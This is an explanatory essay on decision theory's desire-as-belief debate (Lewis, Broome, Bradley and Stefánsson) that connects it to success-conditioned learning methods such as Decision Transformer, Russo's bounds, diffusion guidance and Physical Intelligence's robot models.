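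For the chess reader, let good-A be "if White castled, White would win", and suppose that in every possibility where White doesn't castle, castling would have led to the same result. The conditional is then true in the possibilities where White wins, to which the reader gives a total credence of 0.50. Imaging on castling also gives a White win a probability of 0.50, so this is the utility of castling for someone who cares only about a White win.

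| What she has learned | U(White castles) | Credence in "if White castled, White would win" | V(White castles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| White castles, or would win by castling | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| White castles | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The evidence in the second row has the form "A or good-A", the same form as the evidence that refuted Lewis's thesis. It raises the credence in good-A but leaves V unchanged. It raises U by the same amount as the credence, so the causal thesis still holds.

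Williams objects that imaging is a bad guide to action. He describes a game in which the devil tosses a fair coin a very large number of times. If you play, you go to hell if the coin lands heads every time, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you don't play, you get one. The chance of hell is tiny, but hell is so bad that a theory that weights outcomes by their chances recommends not playing. But on some accounts of counterfactuals, including ones that Lewis and Williams have defended, it is simply true that if you played, the coin would not land heads every time. Imaging then gives hell no weight and recommends playing for the extra sweet. John Hawthorne has pointed to cases in which we could be certain of a counterfactual when the corresponding chance is only 1/3. In a game based on such a case, imaging would recommend playing even though you would probably lose.

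A defender of imaging could blame these accounts of counterfactuals. But Williams thinks that any account will have a consequence like this unless imaging always agrees with the chances, in which case the proof that uses chances would apply again. The anti-Humean could also use imaging only to measure desire and let chances determine which acts to choose. But that would again separate what is desirable from what is worth choosing, which is what Byrne and Hájek turned to causal utility to avoid.

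Even if the objection fails, imaging doesn't help with the case of Ann and Bob. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the case also refutes a causal thesis with only two levels of goodness, since a causal decision theorist will have the same attitudes to saving the two friends.

### What a person can learn on its own

Williams thinks a better response is to revise our view of updating, because he doubts that every proposition could be someone's total evidence. In Lewis's 1996 proof, someone learns only "A or good-A".

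When you hear the secretary's remark, your total evidence is more specific than "Meane got the job or hiring Meane would have been good". You also learn that the secretary chose those words instead of telling you who got the job, which might suggest that Meane didn't get it. You may also learn something about the secretary's opinion of Meane. The calculation with three equally likely cells therefore may not apply. Conditionalization could be the right rule even if nobody ever conditionalizes on the quoted proposition.

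This doesn't save the thesis if people can still learn ordinary facts. In his 1986 paper on conditionals, Lewis admits that he had no good reason to assume that every proposition could be someone's total evidence. He then proves his result again using only a finite list of the most specific things a person could learn at a given time, exactly one of which must be true.

The same method works for desire. Suppose that the chess reader will next learn who won and does not yet know whether White castled. She cares only that White wins, so the desirability of White's castling will become 1 if she learns that White won and 0 if she learns that White did not. By the thesis, her credence in good-A must change to the same figure. Her present credence in any fixed proposition is the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely each is:

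P(good-A) = 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.50

But the desirability of White's castling is now 0.60. The thesis fails even though she never conditionalizes on anything about goodness. It would still fail if she learned something about values along with the result, as long as she still cared only about winning and didn't find out whether White castled.

Holding the desirability of a trivial truth constant doesn't help either. Once she knows the result, nothing else matters to her, so White's castling is as desirable as a trivial truth. Her credence in good-A would then equal that constant whoever won, so it must equal that constant now. But she currently finds castling 0.10 more desirable than a trivial truth.

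To keep the thesis for propositions such as "White castles", the anti-Humean would have to say that a rational person can't learn the result of a chess game. Williams mentions a suggestion by Andrew McGonigal that might soften this. A person whose desires no longer match her beliefs about goodness may still be rational, but she no longer has the full concept of goodness. The reader could then lose her full concept of goodness by finding out who won.

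Someone might also deny that evidence should ever make us certain. Lewis has some sympathy with this for ordinary people, because if they were certain of their evidence they should be ready to bet on it at any odds, and they might have misread it. He thinks an ideally rational agent would be certain, since it never misreads evidence and would otherwise waste money insuring against mistakes it never makes. For everyone else, he proves the result again with Jeffrey's rule. Suppose the chess reader hears only an unreliable report of the result, which will leave her either 90% or 10% confident that White won. The desirability of White's castling will then be about 0.93 or 0.14. The two reports are equally likely, so her present credence in good-A should be halfway between these figures, about 0.54, which is still not 0.60.

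### Claims about value as tests

The remaining option is to let the order of updates matter. Russell and Hawthorne recommend this to anyone determined to keep principles such as Good News and Comparative Value. Comparative Value is the principle that if you learn that A is better than B, you should find A more desirable than B.

They draw on dynamic semantics, a theory in which the meaning of a sentence is a rule for changing the state of a conversation. The order in which these rules are applied can matter. For example, "it might be raining" can work as a test, which you pass if you haven't ruled out rain. If you hear "it might be raining" and then "it isn't raining", you pass the test and then rule out rain. In the opposite order, you fail the test. You can also accept "it might be raining and it isn't" once but not a second time, because by then you have ruled out rain. Plain factual claims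 still work in the usual way, so their order makes no difference.

Russell and Hawthorne suggest that "A is better than B" is a test of this kind. If so, Comparative Value holds automatically, because you can accept the claim only if your desires already match it.

The account has an odd result in the case of the two boxes. Before you know which boxes are yours, you can accept that owning the $20 box is better than owning the $10 box. Once you are certain that you own both, owning each one is as desirable to you as a trivial truth, so you fail the test and have to reject the claim. A more realistic model might avoid this result.

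A test of this kind also doesn't support Lewis's equation. You either pass the test or fail it, so you can't be, say, 70% confident that hiring Meane would be good. An intermediate degree of desire therefore has no credence to equal.

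## Desire as conditional belief and as expected goodness

An anti-Humean who accepts Lewis's proofs can still keep half of the desire-as-belief thesis. In a passage from 1996 that Hájek and Pettit quote, Lewis restated the thesis as a pair of equations, both of which must hold for every A and every rational state of mind:

V(A) = P(good-A given A)

P(good-A given A) = P(good-A)

The lower equation is Independence, which Lewis's proof refutes. The upper equation is desire as conditional belief, the claim that you desire a thing to the degree that you believe it is good, supposing it is true. Lewis derived it from the original thesis and Invariance.

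The secretary's remark, which refuted the original thesis, is compatible with this version. The remark only ruled out a possibility in which Meane doesn't get the job, and P(good-A given A) doesn't depend on such possibilities.

### A proof of consistency

Desire as conditional belief seems to need a separate proposition good-A for each A, but one proposition is enough for all of them. A fully specific possibility settles every question, including whether it is itself good. Your credence that it is good, given that it is the case, is therefore either 1 or 0, and so is its desirability. Let G be the proposition that is true in exactly the possibilities with desirability 1. Jeffrey's formula makes V(A) the average of these ones and zeros, weighted by how likely each possibility is given A. That average is just the probability of G given A:

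V(A) = P(G given A)

Roughly, G is the proposition that things go well. For the chess reader it is that White wins, and for an AI system it might be that the current episode succeeds. The equation fits the rest of Lewis's framework, as two steps show:

1. For any set of cases S, exactly one of which must hold, P(G given A) is the sum of P(S given A) × P(G given A and S). If we write V for each conditional credence in G, this is Jeffrey's formula.
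2. If she learns E, her credence in G given A becomes P(G given A and E), which equals V(A and E). This is also the new desirability of A, so the equation still holds.

The second step uses Russell and Hawthorne's rule for updating desirabilities, which leaves the value of each fully specific possibility unchanged. Invariance is the special case in which the agent learns A itself, since V(A and A) equals V(A).

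E can be any proposition she hasn't ruled out, including one about goodness. The equation also holds when the evidence is uncertain, as with the faint clues about which of the two chess players had White. The reader's credence that White wins given that White castles is a ratio, so it rises by the same unequal steps as the desirability.

### Why this does not restore the original thesis

The original thesis requires a proposition whose plain credence always equals P(G given A). The proof against Stalnaker's Thesis rules out the natural candidate, the conditional "if A, then G". Bradley and Stefánsson point out that such proofs rule out any fixed proposition whose credence is meant to equal a given conditional credence in every state of mind. The chess reader's 0.60 is therefore a relation between two of her beliefs. It is her credence that White castles and wins divided by her credence that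 White castles.

Etlin (2008) writes in *Desire, belief, and conditional belief* that Lewis's proof seems to leave desires as "at best conditional beliefs about goodness". An anti-Humean might be content with this, because conditional credences follow from ordinary ones, so two people who agreed about everything, including what is good, would have the same desires. But a realist such as Oddie wanted judgements like "hiring Meane would be good" to be beliefs that can be true or false. If the judgement that matches your desire is only a conditional credence, there is no proposition whose truth would make it true.

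Some philosophers accept a similar result about conditionals. Etlin describes "inference ticket" theories, in which someone who asserts an "if" sentence expresses a conditional belief rather than stating a proposition. An anti-Humean could say the same about judgements of goodness, but would then be close to the emotivists, who treat these judgements as expressions of desire. Etlin argues that causal decision theory lets us keep beliefs about goodness that match desires, if we express those beliefs with the kind of conditional people use to make decisions.

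### Many levels of goodness

With a single G, things can only go well or not, so the equation can't say how well. In the case of Ann and Bob, this made it impossible to be almost certain that saving each friend would be good and also find it twice as desirable to save both. Broome avoids the difficulty with desire as expectation, the thesis that a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness. As Bradley and Stefánsson formulate it, we sort the possibilities by how good they are and write G-i for the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Then

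V(A) = the sum, over all levels i, of i × P(G-i given A)

Suppose the world is good to degree 0 if both friends drown, 1 if exactly one survives and 2 if both survive. Each has a 10% chance of surviving, independently of the other. If Ann survives, there is a 90% chance that Bob drowns and a 10% chance that he survives too, so the desirability of her survival is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The desirability of both surviving is 2. You can be completely certain that each outcome would be good, because your certainty no longer has to measure how good it would be.

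The thesis applies its levels to the whole world, not to single things such as a $10 box, so it also avoids the difficulty that Russell and Hawthorne found for Exact Value.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that the thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula if the levels exist and each possibility is as desirable as it is good. Every possibility in G-i then has desirability i, so V(A and G-i) is i. Substituting this into Jeffrey's formula, with the levels as the cases, gives Broome's equation. A causal version follows in the same way from the formula for U. The proof of consistency for a single G also works here, because learning changes the probability of each level given A but not which possibilities belong to each level.

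Because the thesis follows from so little, it can't settle the dispute about Hume. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. In his view, they disagree about what makes one world better than another. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine this, and anti-Humeans deny it.

Broome's version defines a person's desires entirely from her beliefs, including her beliefs about how good complete outcomes are. Williams takes its consistency as evidence that decision theory isn't biased against anti-Humeans, but he adds that it is natural to want more. People don't usually form judgements about complete outcomes. They judge, for example, that giving this money to charity would be good, and an anti-Humean would like that belief to be able to motivate them. In Broome's version, the desire to give the money matches the average goodness of the ways the world might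 be if they gave it, and doesn't have to match any single belief about giving.

### Desire by Necessity

Lewis discussed the same idea in 1996 under the name "Desire by Necessity". The name fits the anti-Humean reading, in which every rational person must value each complete possibility by how good it is. According to Collins, expected values can change either because a person's beliefs change or because the person values the possibilities differently. If the values of the possibilities are necessary, only a change in belief can change expected values. Two rational people with the same credences could then never want different things, which a Humean must deny.

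Lewis nevertheless dismissed the view as "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". He said little about why, but the simplest case suggests a reason. The desirability of G is P(G given G), which is 1 however confident you are that things will go well, so no belief produces the desire for G. A Humean could say that you have one basic desire, that things go well, and that you use your beliefs to work out what would serve it. She would object only to the claim that rationality requires this desire. Lewis's original opponent, by contrast, held that beliefs about goodness give rise to desires.

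This isn't as far from the original view as it seems, because beliefs about what is good can still change every other desire. Suppose again that you are 60% confident that ability matters more than pleasantness, and that this confidence doesn't depend on who gets the job. Let G be the proposition that the job goes to the candidate with the quality that matters more. The desirability of hiring Meane, the abler philosopher, is then 0.60. If a trusted colleague persuades you to raise your confidence to 90%, the desirability rises to 0.90. You can conditionalize on the colleague's advice here, whereas Bradley and List had to exclude such advice from their construction because it connects facts with values.

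In *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen treats Lewis's thesis and Broome's as a single thesis and proves that it and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. The two-step proof shows that the thesis alone is consistent with Jeffrey's formula and conditionalization. At least one of the three conditions must therefore require more than those two rules do, and a defender of the thesis can look for one to reject.

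An assumption that looks harmless can easily trivialize the thesis. One such assumption is that your credence that A is good to degree i equals your credence that the world is good to degree i given A. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, Broome insisted that we not assume this. If the propositions are fixed, the assumption again requires an unconditional credence that always equals a conditional one.

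Some philosophers would rather do without degrees of goodness. Nissan-Rozen's earlier doctoral thesis, *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)* (2011), asks how someone should choose when she finds her own moral judgements inconsistent. For example, she might judge act A better than B and B better than C, but not A better than C. He treats her as uncertain which of her judgements are true, and concludes that an account of her choices should use only her degrees of belief in comparisons, such as "A is morally better than B". But when he tries to build this account by extending Leonard Savage's decision theory, he reaches another triviality result. Russell and Hawthorne's argument against Comparative Value also shows that replacing numbers with comparisons doesn't automatically avoid triviality.

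### Levels that move with what you expect

Another troublesome addition is the assumption that the desirability of a trivial truth never changes. In Broome's thesis, this desirability is how good you expect the world to be, so it can be constant only if you already know exactly how good the world is.

Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the desirability of the trivial truth is constant, so they face an apparent contradiction. On that assumption, the desirability of A usually changes when you learn A. But Jeffrey's formula entails Broome's thesis, and learning A by conditionalization doesn't change any probability given A, so the right-hand side of Broome's equation should stay the same.

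They answer that "the world is good to degree i" doesn't pick out a fixed set of possibilities. It picks out the possibilities that you currently value at i. On their account, someone who learns A revises three things: how likely each possibility is, how desirable it is, and which possibilities belong to each level. If we write G-i(V) for the set of possibilities to which V assigns the value i, their version of the thesis is

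V(A) = the sum, over all levels i, of i × P(G-i(V) given A)

In the two-box example, setting the trivial truth at zero puts the possible results of $100, $80 and $0 at levels 35, 15 and −65. When you learn that Box B is yours, the possibility in which you have it falls from level 15 to 0. Its desirability also falls by 15, so the equation holds before and after.

The same approach lets Bradley and Stefánsson keep a many-level version of Lewis's original equation, in which V(A) is the sum of i × P(A is good to degree i). The proofs about conditionals don't apply to this version, because they assume that learning never changes which possibilities make a proposition true. Hájek and Pettit proposed avoiding Lewis's proofs by letting the content of claims about goodness vary. Bradley and Stefánsson go further and argue that Jeffrey's theory would contradict itself if that content didn't vary.

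But the example of the boxes doesn't require goodness to vary. We could leave each possibility at its level in dollars and subtract the goodness you expected anyway:

V(A) = the sum of i × P(G-i given A) − the sum of i × P(G-i)

This gives Box B the same desirabilities as before, 15 and then 0. The propositions about goodness stay fixed, and only the starting point of the scale changes. Bradley and Stefánsson need the content of these propositions to vary because they want desirability to equal expected goodness, with nothing subtracted.

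Their version also holds for any person, whatever she wants. G-i(V) is by definition the set of possibilities that she values at i, so the equation only requires her to value a thing at the average of the values she gives to the ways it could come about. A person whose desires conflicted with everything she believed about the good would satisfy it. Bradley and Stefánsson say the levels may be interpreted in any way, for instance as degrees to which a person's own desires are satisfied. They add that an anti-Humean can hold that the levels change because a person's beliefs about what is good have changed. This claim would make the view anti-Humean, but it is a further claim about where desires come from, and the equation doesn't support it.

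### Utility as a probability of success

Many levels of goodness may not even be necessary, because we can turn any scale of desirability with an upper and a lower limit into the probability of a single proposition. Rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Then imagine attaching a label, "success" or "failure", to each complete outcome by a random draw, in which the chance of "success" equals the outcome's value. The probability of success given A is then

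P(success given A) = the sum, over all outcomes w, of P(w given A) × value of w

The right-hand side is Jeffrey's formula for V(A). In the two-box example, $100 is always labelled "success", $80 is labelled "success" 80% of the time, and an empty box never is. The probability of success is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 given Box A and 0.8 given Box B. The label gives you something to be only 80% sure of with Box B, which Lewis's original thesis did not.

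Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, give the random draw a more natural form. They imagine someone called Nemo who ranks gambles by how likely each is to pay at least as much as a benchmark, which is a random amount of money. If Nemo's utility for money rises from 0 to 1, we can read the utility of a sum as the probability that the benchmark is no higher. The expected utility of a gamble is then the probability that it meets the benchmark. If every amount from $0 to $100 is equally likely to be the benchmark, $80 meets it with probability 0.8.

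This translation turns attitudes that economists usually treat as tastes into probabilities. Suppose that Nemo would accept $25 for certain in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing. Economists would usually say that he dislikes risk, but in this translation he thinks there is a 50% chance that the benchmark is $25 or less, so $25 already gives him an even chance of success. Castagnoli and Li Calzi say that such a person "believes in Murphy's Law", because he treats the worst outcomes as the most likely values of the benchmark. Differences in utility also become probabilities. If $80 has a utility 0.3 higher than $50, there is a 30% chance that the benchmark lies between the two.

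They extend the result from money to any prizes that a person can rank in a suitably continuous way. But the benchmark must be independent of the gambles. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads, another pays $100 if it lands tails, and the benchmark is $100 on heads and $0 on tails. The tickets have the same expected utility because they offer the same prizes at the same odds, but the heads ticket always meets the benchmark, while the tails ticket meets it only half the time. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, therefore treat expected utility as a special case of ranking by a benchmark.

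The translation also fails if value has no upper limit. If saving each additional friend always added the same value, no rescaling would fit all the values between 0 and 1. Russell and Hawthorne think it plausible that values are unbounded in this way.

### Whether the translation turns desires into beliefs

A random label gives anti-Humeans little support for the claim that desires are beliefs, because the translation works for any preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility and have suitable limits. Someone who preferred an empty box to $100 could label every empty box "success" and every $100 "failure". Her desires would then match the probability of success as well as yours do. But she chose the labels to fit her desires, so the translation presupposes those desires.

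Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the benchmark might represent the value of walking away from the gamble, a minimum that Nemo needs but doesn't know exactly, or the kind of prize that someone in his position could fairly expect. They admit that they don't find any of these interpretations completely convincing.

Sometimes the benchmark is real. Suppose you owe somewhere between $0 and $100, you don't know how much, and you care only about being able to pay the debt. Your 80% confidence that $80 would be enough is then an ordinary belief, and evidence can change it. If you learned that you owed $50, you would no longer care whether you received $80 or $100.

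If you simply like money, there is no debt to find out about, but you could still imagine the random draw and learn that it came out as "success". The probability of success given Box B would then rise from 0.8 to 1, but you would still regard $80 as worse than $100, so the equation would no longer hold. To restore it, you would have to care about the label itself, as the debtor cares about paying the debt. Otherwise, the translation reproduces your preferences only as long as you learn nothing about the label except through the outcome.

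Even when success is something real, credences alone don't determine what a person wants. Imagine two chess readers with exactly the same credences, one of whom hopes that White wins while the other hopes that White doesn't:

| | Desirability if she wants White to win | Desirability if she wants White not to win |
|---|---|---|
| White castles | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| White does not castle | 0.35 | 0.65 |

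Each figure is a conditional credence, and both readers have all four. The readers differ only in which proposition counts as success. A Humean will say this is a difference in desire. An anti-Humean who accepts Desire by Necessity will answer that chess results are too trivial to be anyone's basic concern, and that if the readers also agreed about what is good, they would want the same thing. The equation V(A) = P(G given A) is compatible with both answers, because it relates desires to beliefs only once G has been chosen.

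## What a success-conditioned predictor computes

For someone who cares only about success, the desirability of an action is P(G given A), the probability of success given the action. A model that learns from successful records instead estimates P(A given G), the probability of the action given success. For White's castling, the chess reader's figure for P(G given A) was 0.60, and the figure for P(A given G) was 0.72. The model's performance depends on how these two probabilities are related.

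### From records to actions

A company that wants a robot to fold shirts can proceed as follows:

1. Let people or an earlier model steer the robot through many attempts, and record what the cameras showed and how the arms moved.
2. Label each attempt "success" or "failure".
3. Train a model to predict the next movement from the current situation and the label.
4. Put the robot to work, always supply the label "success", and carry out the movements that the model predicts.

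The result is a success-conditioned predictor, a model that acts by sampling from its prediction of the next action given success. Sampling means that if the model assigns a 70% probability to lifting the left sleeve first, the robot does so in 70% of such situations.

Developers can also discard the failures and train only on the successes, so they don't need the label. For example, they may have a language model write many answers to a math problem, keep the correct ones, and train the model on those. Russo treats this as the same method, with the text so far as the situation and the next piece of text as the action.

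The starting policy is the set of probabilities with which actions occur before any conditioning on success. It may describe people, an earlier model or a mixture of both. In any given situation, P(A given G) is P(A and G) divided by P(G), and P(A and G) equals P(A) × P(G given A). Therefore

P(A given G) = P(A) × P(G given A) / P(G)

This is Bayes' rule, where P(A) is the starting probability of the action and P(G) is the success rate of the starting policy. For castling, the rule gives 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 0.72, and for not castling it gives 0.40 × 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.28.

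An action's advantage is P(G given A) − P(G), or how much it raises the probability of success. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success changes each action's probability by a fraction equal to its advantage divided by P(G). Castling has an advantage of 0.10 and P(G) is 0.50, so castling's probability rises by a fifth, from 0.60 to 0.72.

A success-conditioned predictor multiplies each action's desirability by its starting probability, rather than simply choosing the most desirable action. An action that never occurs under the starting policy stays at probability 0, however good it would have been, and a poor action that sometimes works keeps some of its probability.

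### Rewards as commands

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposes this kind of conditioning as an alternative to standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Standard methods predict the reward that will follow from an action and use the prediction to choose. Schmidhuber's network instead takes as input a command to get a certain amount of reward within a certain time, and it outputs a probability for each possible next action. Schmidhuber calls the variable that holds the requested reward "desire".

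Every stretch of past behaviour can serve as a training example of how to get the reward it produced. If a robot collected 5 points in 20 steps, its actions show how to obey the command "5 points in 20 steps", even if its user had wanted 50 points. A single trial of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. If the records contain two equally long paths around an obstacle, the network may learn to take each half the time. After training, the user can request more reward than the network has ever obtained, for instance twice as much, and rely on it to generalize.

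*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the idea has had most success with transformers, the type of network used in language models. Lili Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known example, Decision Transformer, in 2021. It generates actions conditional on a high return (the total reward of an episode). By Bayes' rule, even a perfect predictor will often take a bad action if the starting policy strongly favours it. The original paper's informal claim that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions", which Russo quotes, therefore can't be true in general.

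### How much conditioning helps

Russo illustrates the method's main weakness with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. One lever pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. Someone who pulls each lever half the time succeeds half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of pulling the levers to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better lever would raise it to 0.505, so conditioning achieves 1% of the possible gain. More data wouldn't help, because these figures already assume perfect conditioning.

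The small gain is an instance of a general result. Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every situation:

- The relative improvement is the average advantage of the newly chosen actions, divided by P(G).
- The policy change is the average squared fraction by which the actions' probabilities change, weighted by their starting probabilities.
- The action-influence is the average squared advantage divided by the square of P(G), with the same weights. It measures how much success depends on which action the starting policy happens to produce.

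The equality follows from Bayes' rule. The relative change in each action's probability is its advantage divided by P(G), so the policy change and the action-influence are both averages of the squares of these ratios. The improvement has the same value because advantages average to zero under the starting policy, so only the changes in probability contribute to the new average. Each relative change is proportional to the action's advantage, so multiplying the two gives squared advantages again.

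In the chess example, conditioning raises the probability of castling by 20% and lowers that of not castling by 30%. The policy change is therefore 0.60 × 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.09 = 0.06. If castling really affects White's chances, and isn't just a sign of a stronger player, the new win rate is

0.72 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.53

This is 6% higher than the original 0.50. For the two levers, all three quantities are 0.0001.

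Developers can use this result without running the new policy and labelling its attempts, which can be expensive. They can measure how much the policy changed by comparing the old and new models on the successful records they already have. If the two models behave almost identically, developers can expect almost no improvement.

### When a bad habit survives

The difference between two actions can also be large and still have little effect. Suppose that the starting policy takes one action 99% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those cases. The remaining 1% of the time it takes another action, which succeeds in 90% of cases. The overall success rate is

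0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108

The probability of the worse action given success is 0.099 / 0.108, or about 92%. It remains this high because the worse action was 99 times as common before conditioning, while the better action is only nine times as likely to succeed. Conditioning raises the success rate from 10.8% to 16.7%, but always taking the better action would raise it to 90%.

Russo explains this caution by showing that conditioning solves an optimization problem. Judged one step at a time, it gives the largest improvement possible within a limit on how much the policy changes. The action-influence sets this limit, so developers don't have to choose it. Under this measure, adding probability to a rare action counts as a large change, whereas moving it from one common action to another counts as a fairly small one. In the example, the limit is about 0.54, and no policy within it can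 give the better action a probability above 8.3%.

One way to go further is to raise the success term to a power w:

new probability of A = P(A) × P(G given A)^w / constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting policy corresponds to w = 0 and ordinary conditioning to w = 1. In this example, each increase of 1 in w multiplies the odds of the better action by nine:

| w | Probability of the better action | Success rate |
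|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 88.8% |

At the fourth power, the better action has become about as dominant as the worse one was at the start.

For a single choice like this one, developers could get the same result by conditioning on success, collecting new attempts from the resulting policy and conditioning again. Four rounds would have the same effect as the fourth power. With Russo's two levers, the better one would reach a probability of 99% after about 230 rounds. In longer tasks the two methods differ, because each round also changes what the system does after the action. Russo warns that repeated conditioning could stall, since nothing forces the system to try new actions.

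### The guarantee of no harm

Conditioning may help very little, but Russo proves that exact conditioning never makes a system worse, even on tasks with many steps. From any situation, the success rate rises by a fraction at least as large as the action-influence there.

The guarantee requires the model to predict P(A given G) perfectly and G to be what its developers want. Real models make errors, and Russo derives a limit on how much these errors can change the success rate. The limit is tightest when the effects of actions are certain, as when a language model adds a word to a text. Where chance plays a part, records of success also contain good luck. For example, games that White won probably contain more blunders by Black than other games do. A program can copy White's moves but can't make Black blunder, so it may reach positions that are rare in those games and in which its predictions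 are less reliable.

Conditioning on success is also closely related to standard reinforcement learning. The classic REINFORCE algorithm adjusts a model slightly in the direction that most increases its success rate, collects new attempts and repeats. Russo shows that when each attempt either succeeds or fails, a small step of training the model to imitate its successful attempts moves it in the same direction. So we can't always tell from the training procedure whether developers were teaching a model to predict success or to achieve it.

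### Conditioning on luck

When outcomes come as scores, developers have to decide which scores count as success. Suppose that a steady option always returns 0.6, while a gamble returns 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The gamble is worth only 0.1 on average. A starting policy that takes each option half the time has an average return of 0.35. Conditioning on success changes this in different ways, depending on the definition of success:

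| What counts as success | Probability of the steady option | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 50% | 0.35 |
| A random label, with a chance equal to the return | 86% | 0.53 |
| A return above 0.5 | 91% | 0.55 |
| A return of 1 | 0% | 0.10 |

If the developers condition on a return of 1, the model always gambles, and its average return falls below that of the starting policy. The model's prediction is correct, since everyone in the records who received 1 had gambled. But the developers wanted a high average return, and the probability of the highest possible return is a poor guide to that.

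The random label, which also translated utility into a probability of success, preserves the guarantee of no harm. It makes the success rate equal to the average return, so raising one raises the other. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 does slightly better because it separates the two options more sharply.

Russo shows that replacing the real aim with another standard multiplies the one-step improvement by two factors. One is how much more sharply the new standard separates the actions. The other is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the two standards. If that correlation is negative, conditioning makes performance on the real aim worse. Russo illustrates this with a hundred options, one of which reliably returns about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds for success favour the reliable option and work better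 than the random label. Still higher thresholds eventually favour the volatile options, and the average return falls below its starting level.

If the requested return is higher than any in the records, P(G) estimated from those records is 0, and Bayes' rule is undefined because it divides by P(G). The model still produces an action, but that action depends on how the network extrapolates, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

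### Exponential weights

Control as inference also chooses actions by conditioning, but it multiplies each action's starting probability by e^(k × value of A) instead of by the probability of success. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, explain that these exponential weights give the best compromise between a high average value and staying close to a starting distribution, with k setting the balance. Exponential weights depend on differences in value, whereas success conditioning depends on ratios of success rates, so that an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. If success rates are used as the values, k has to be about 11 to give the better action in the earlier example its 98.5%. The two rules agree if the value of an action is the logarithm of its probability of success, and k then plays the role of w. According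 to Russo, practical algorithms for uncertain environments keep the environment's probabilities fixed and adjust only the system's actions, so they don't treat good luck as something the system can choose.

### Choosing the power after training

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies the power w with a technique from image generation. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image, or into a movement of a robot arm, through a series of small corrections. Frans, Park and colleagues train one network on labelled records but leave out the label in a tenth of the examples, so the network learns both P(A given G) and P(A). When the system acts, it computes each correction with and without the label "success" and multiplies the difference by w. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of P(A given G) to P(A) is proportional to P(G given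 A), so multiplying the difference by w corresponds to raising P(G given A) to the power w. Developers can change w without retraining the model, because w is used only when the system acts.

Frans and colleagues prove that the policy is at least as good as the starting policy for every w ≥ 0, provided that the system samples exactly from the formula. They tested the method only in simulations. In tasks where the system had to reach a given goal, they compared w = 3 with ordinary conditioning. The success rate rose from 4% to 30% in a very large maze and from 13% to 37% in a task where a robot arm moved a cube using camera images. It rose in most tasks, but fell from 46% to 41% in another maze and stayed at 0 on the hardest puzzle.

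### Robots conditioned on a mark of quality

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used conditioning to improve real robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The model is conditioned on the advantage of each action instead of the success of the whole attempt. People label the attempts as successes or failures, and a separate network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. An action has a high advantage if things go better after it than this network had predicted. During training, the model's input includes "Advantage: positive" for actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. When the robot performs a task, the input always contains "Advantage: positive".

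Physical Intelligence's own account of the work, *π∗0.6* (2025), uses espresso-making to explain why it is useful to judge single actions. A robot may pick up the machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and fail only later, when it tries to insert the holder. A network that predicts outcomes can detect the bad grasp from the drop in the expected result.

Perfect marks would solve both bandit examples in one step. In each, only the better action has a positive advantage, so conditioning on the mark would always select it. But marking actions requires estimating their advantages first, which conditioning on success does not. In Russo's example, the advantages of the two levers are only 0.005 and −0.005, so a slight error could put the mark on the wrong lever.

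With marks like these, the power w should make no difference, because if the mark depends only on the situation and the action, its probability given an action is either 0 or 1, and neither number changes when raised to a positive power. Yet Frans and colleagues found that varying w could still improve performance, which suggests that the trained networks only approximate the formula.

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with a version that had learned from demonstrations but had not practised on the robot. Practice more than doubled successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded about 90% of the time or more on every task except varied laundry, and it made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

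Part of this improvement came from people taking over during some of the training to correct the robot's mistakes. The developers always marked these corrections as positive. But the robot also improved without them. In one test, it had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the earlier version fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues also used the data from another laundry task to test a method that weights actions exponentially by their advantage. With this method, the robot reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly.

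The company's next model, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses several marks at once. It is trained on good and bad demonstrations and on attempts by earlier models. The input includes how long the attempt took, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is in use, the input is always set to a quality of 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recorded attempts reached.

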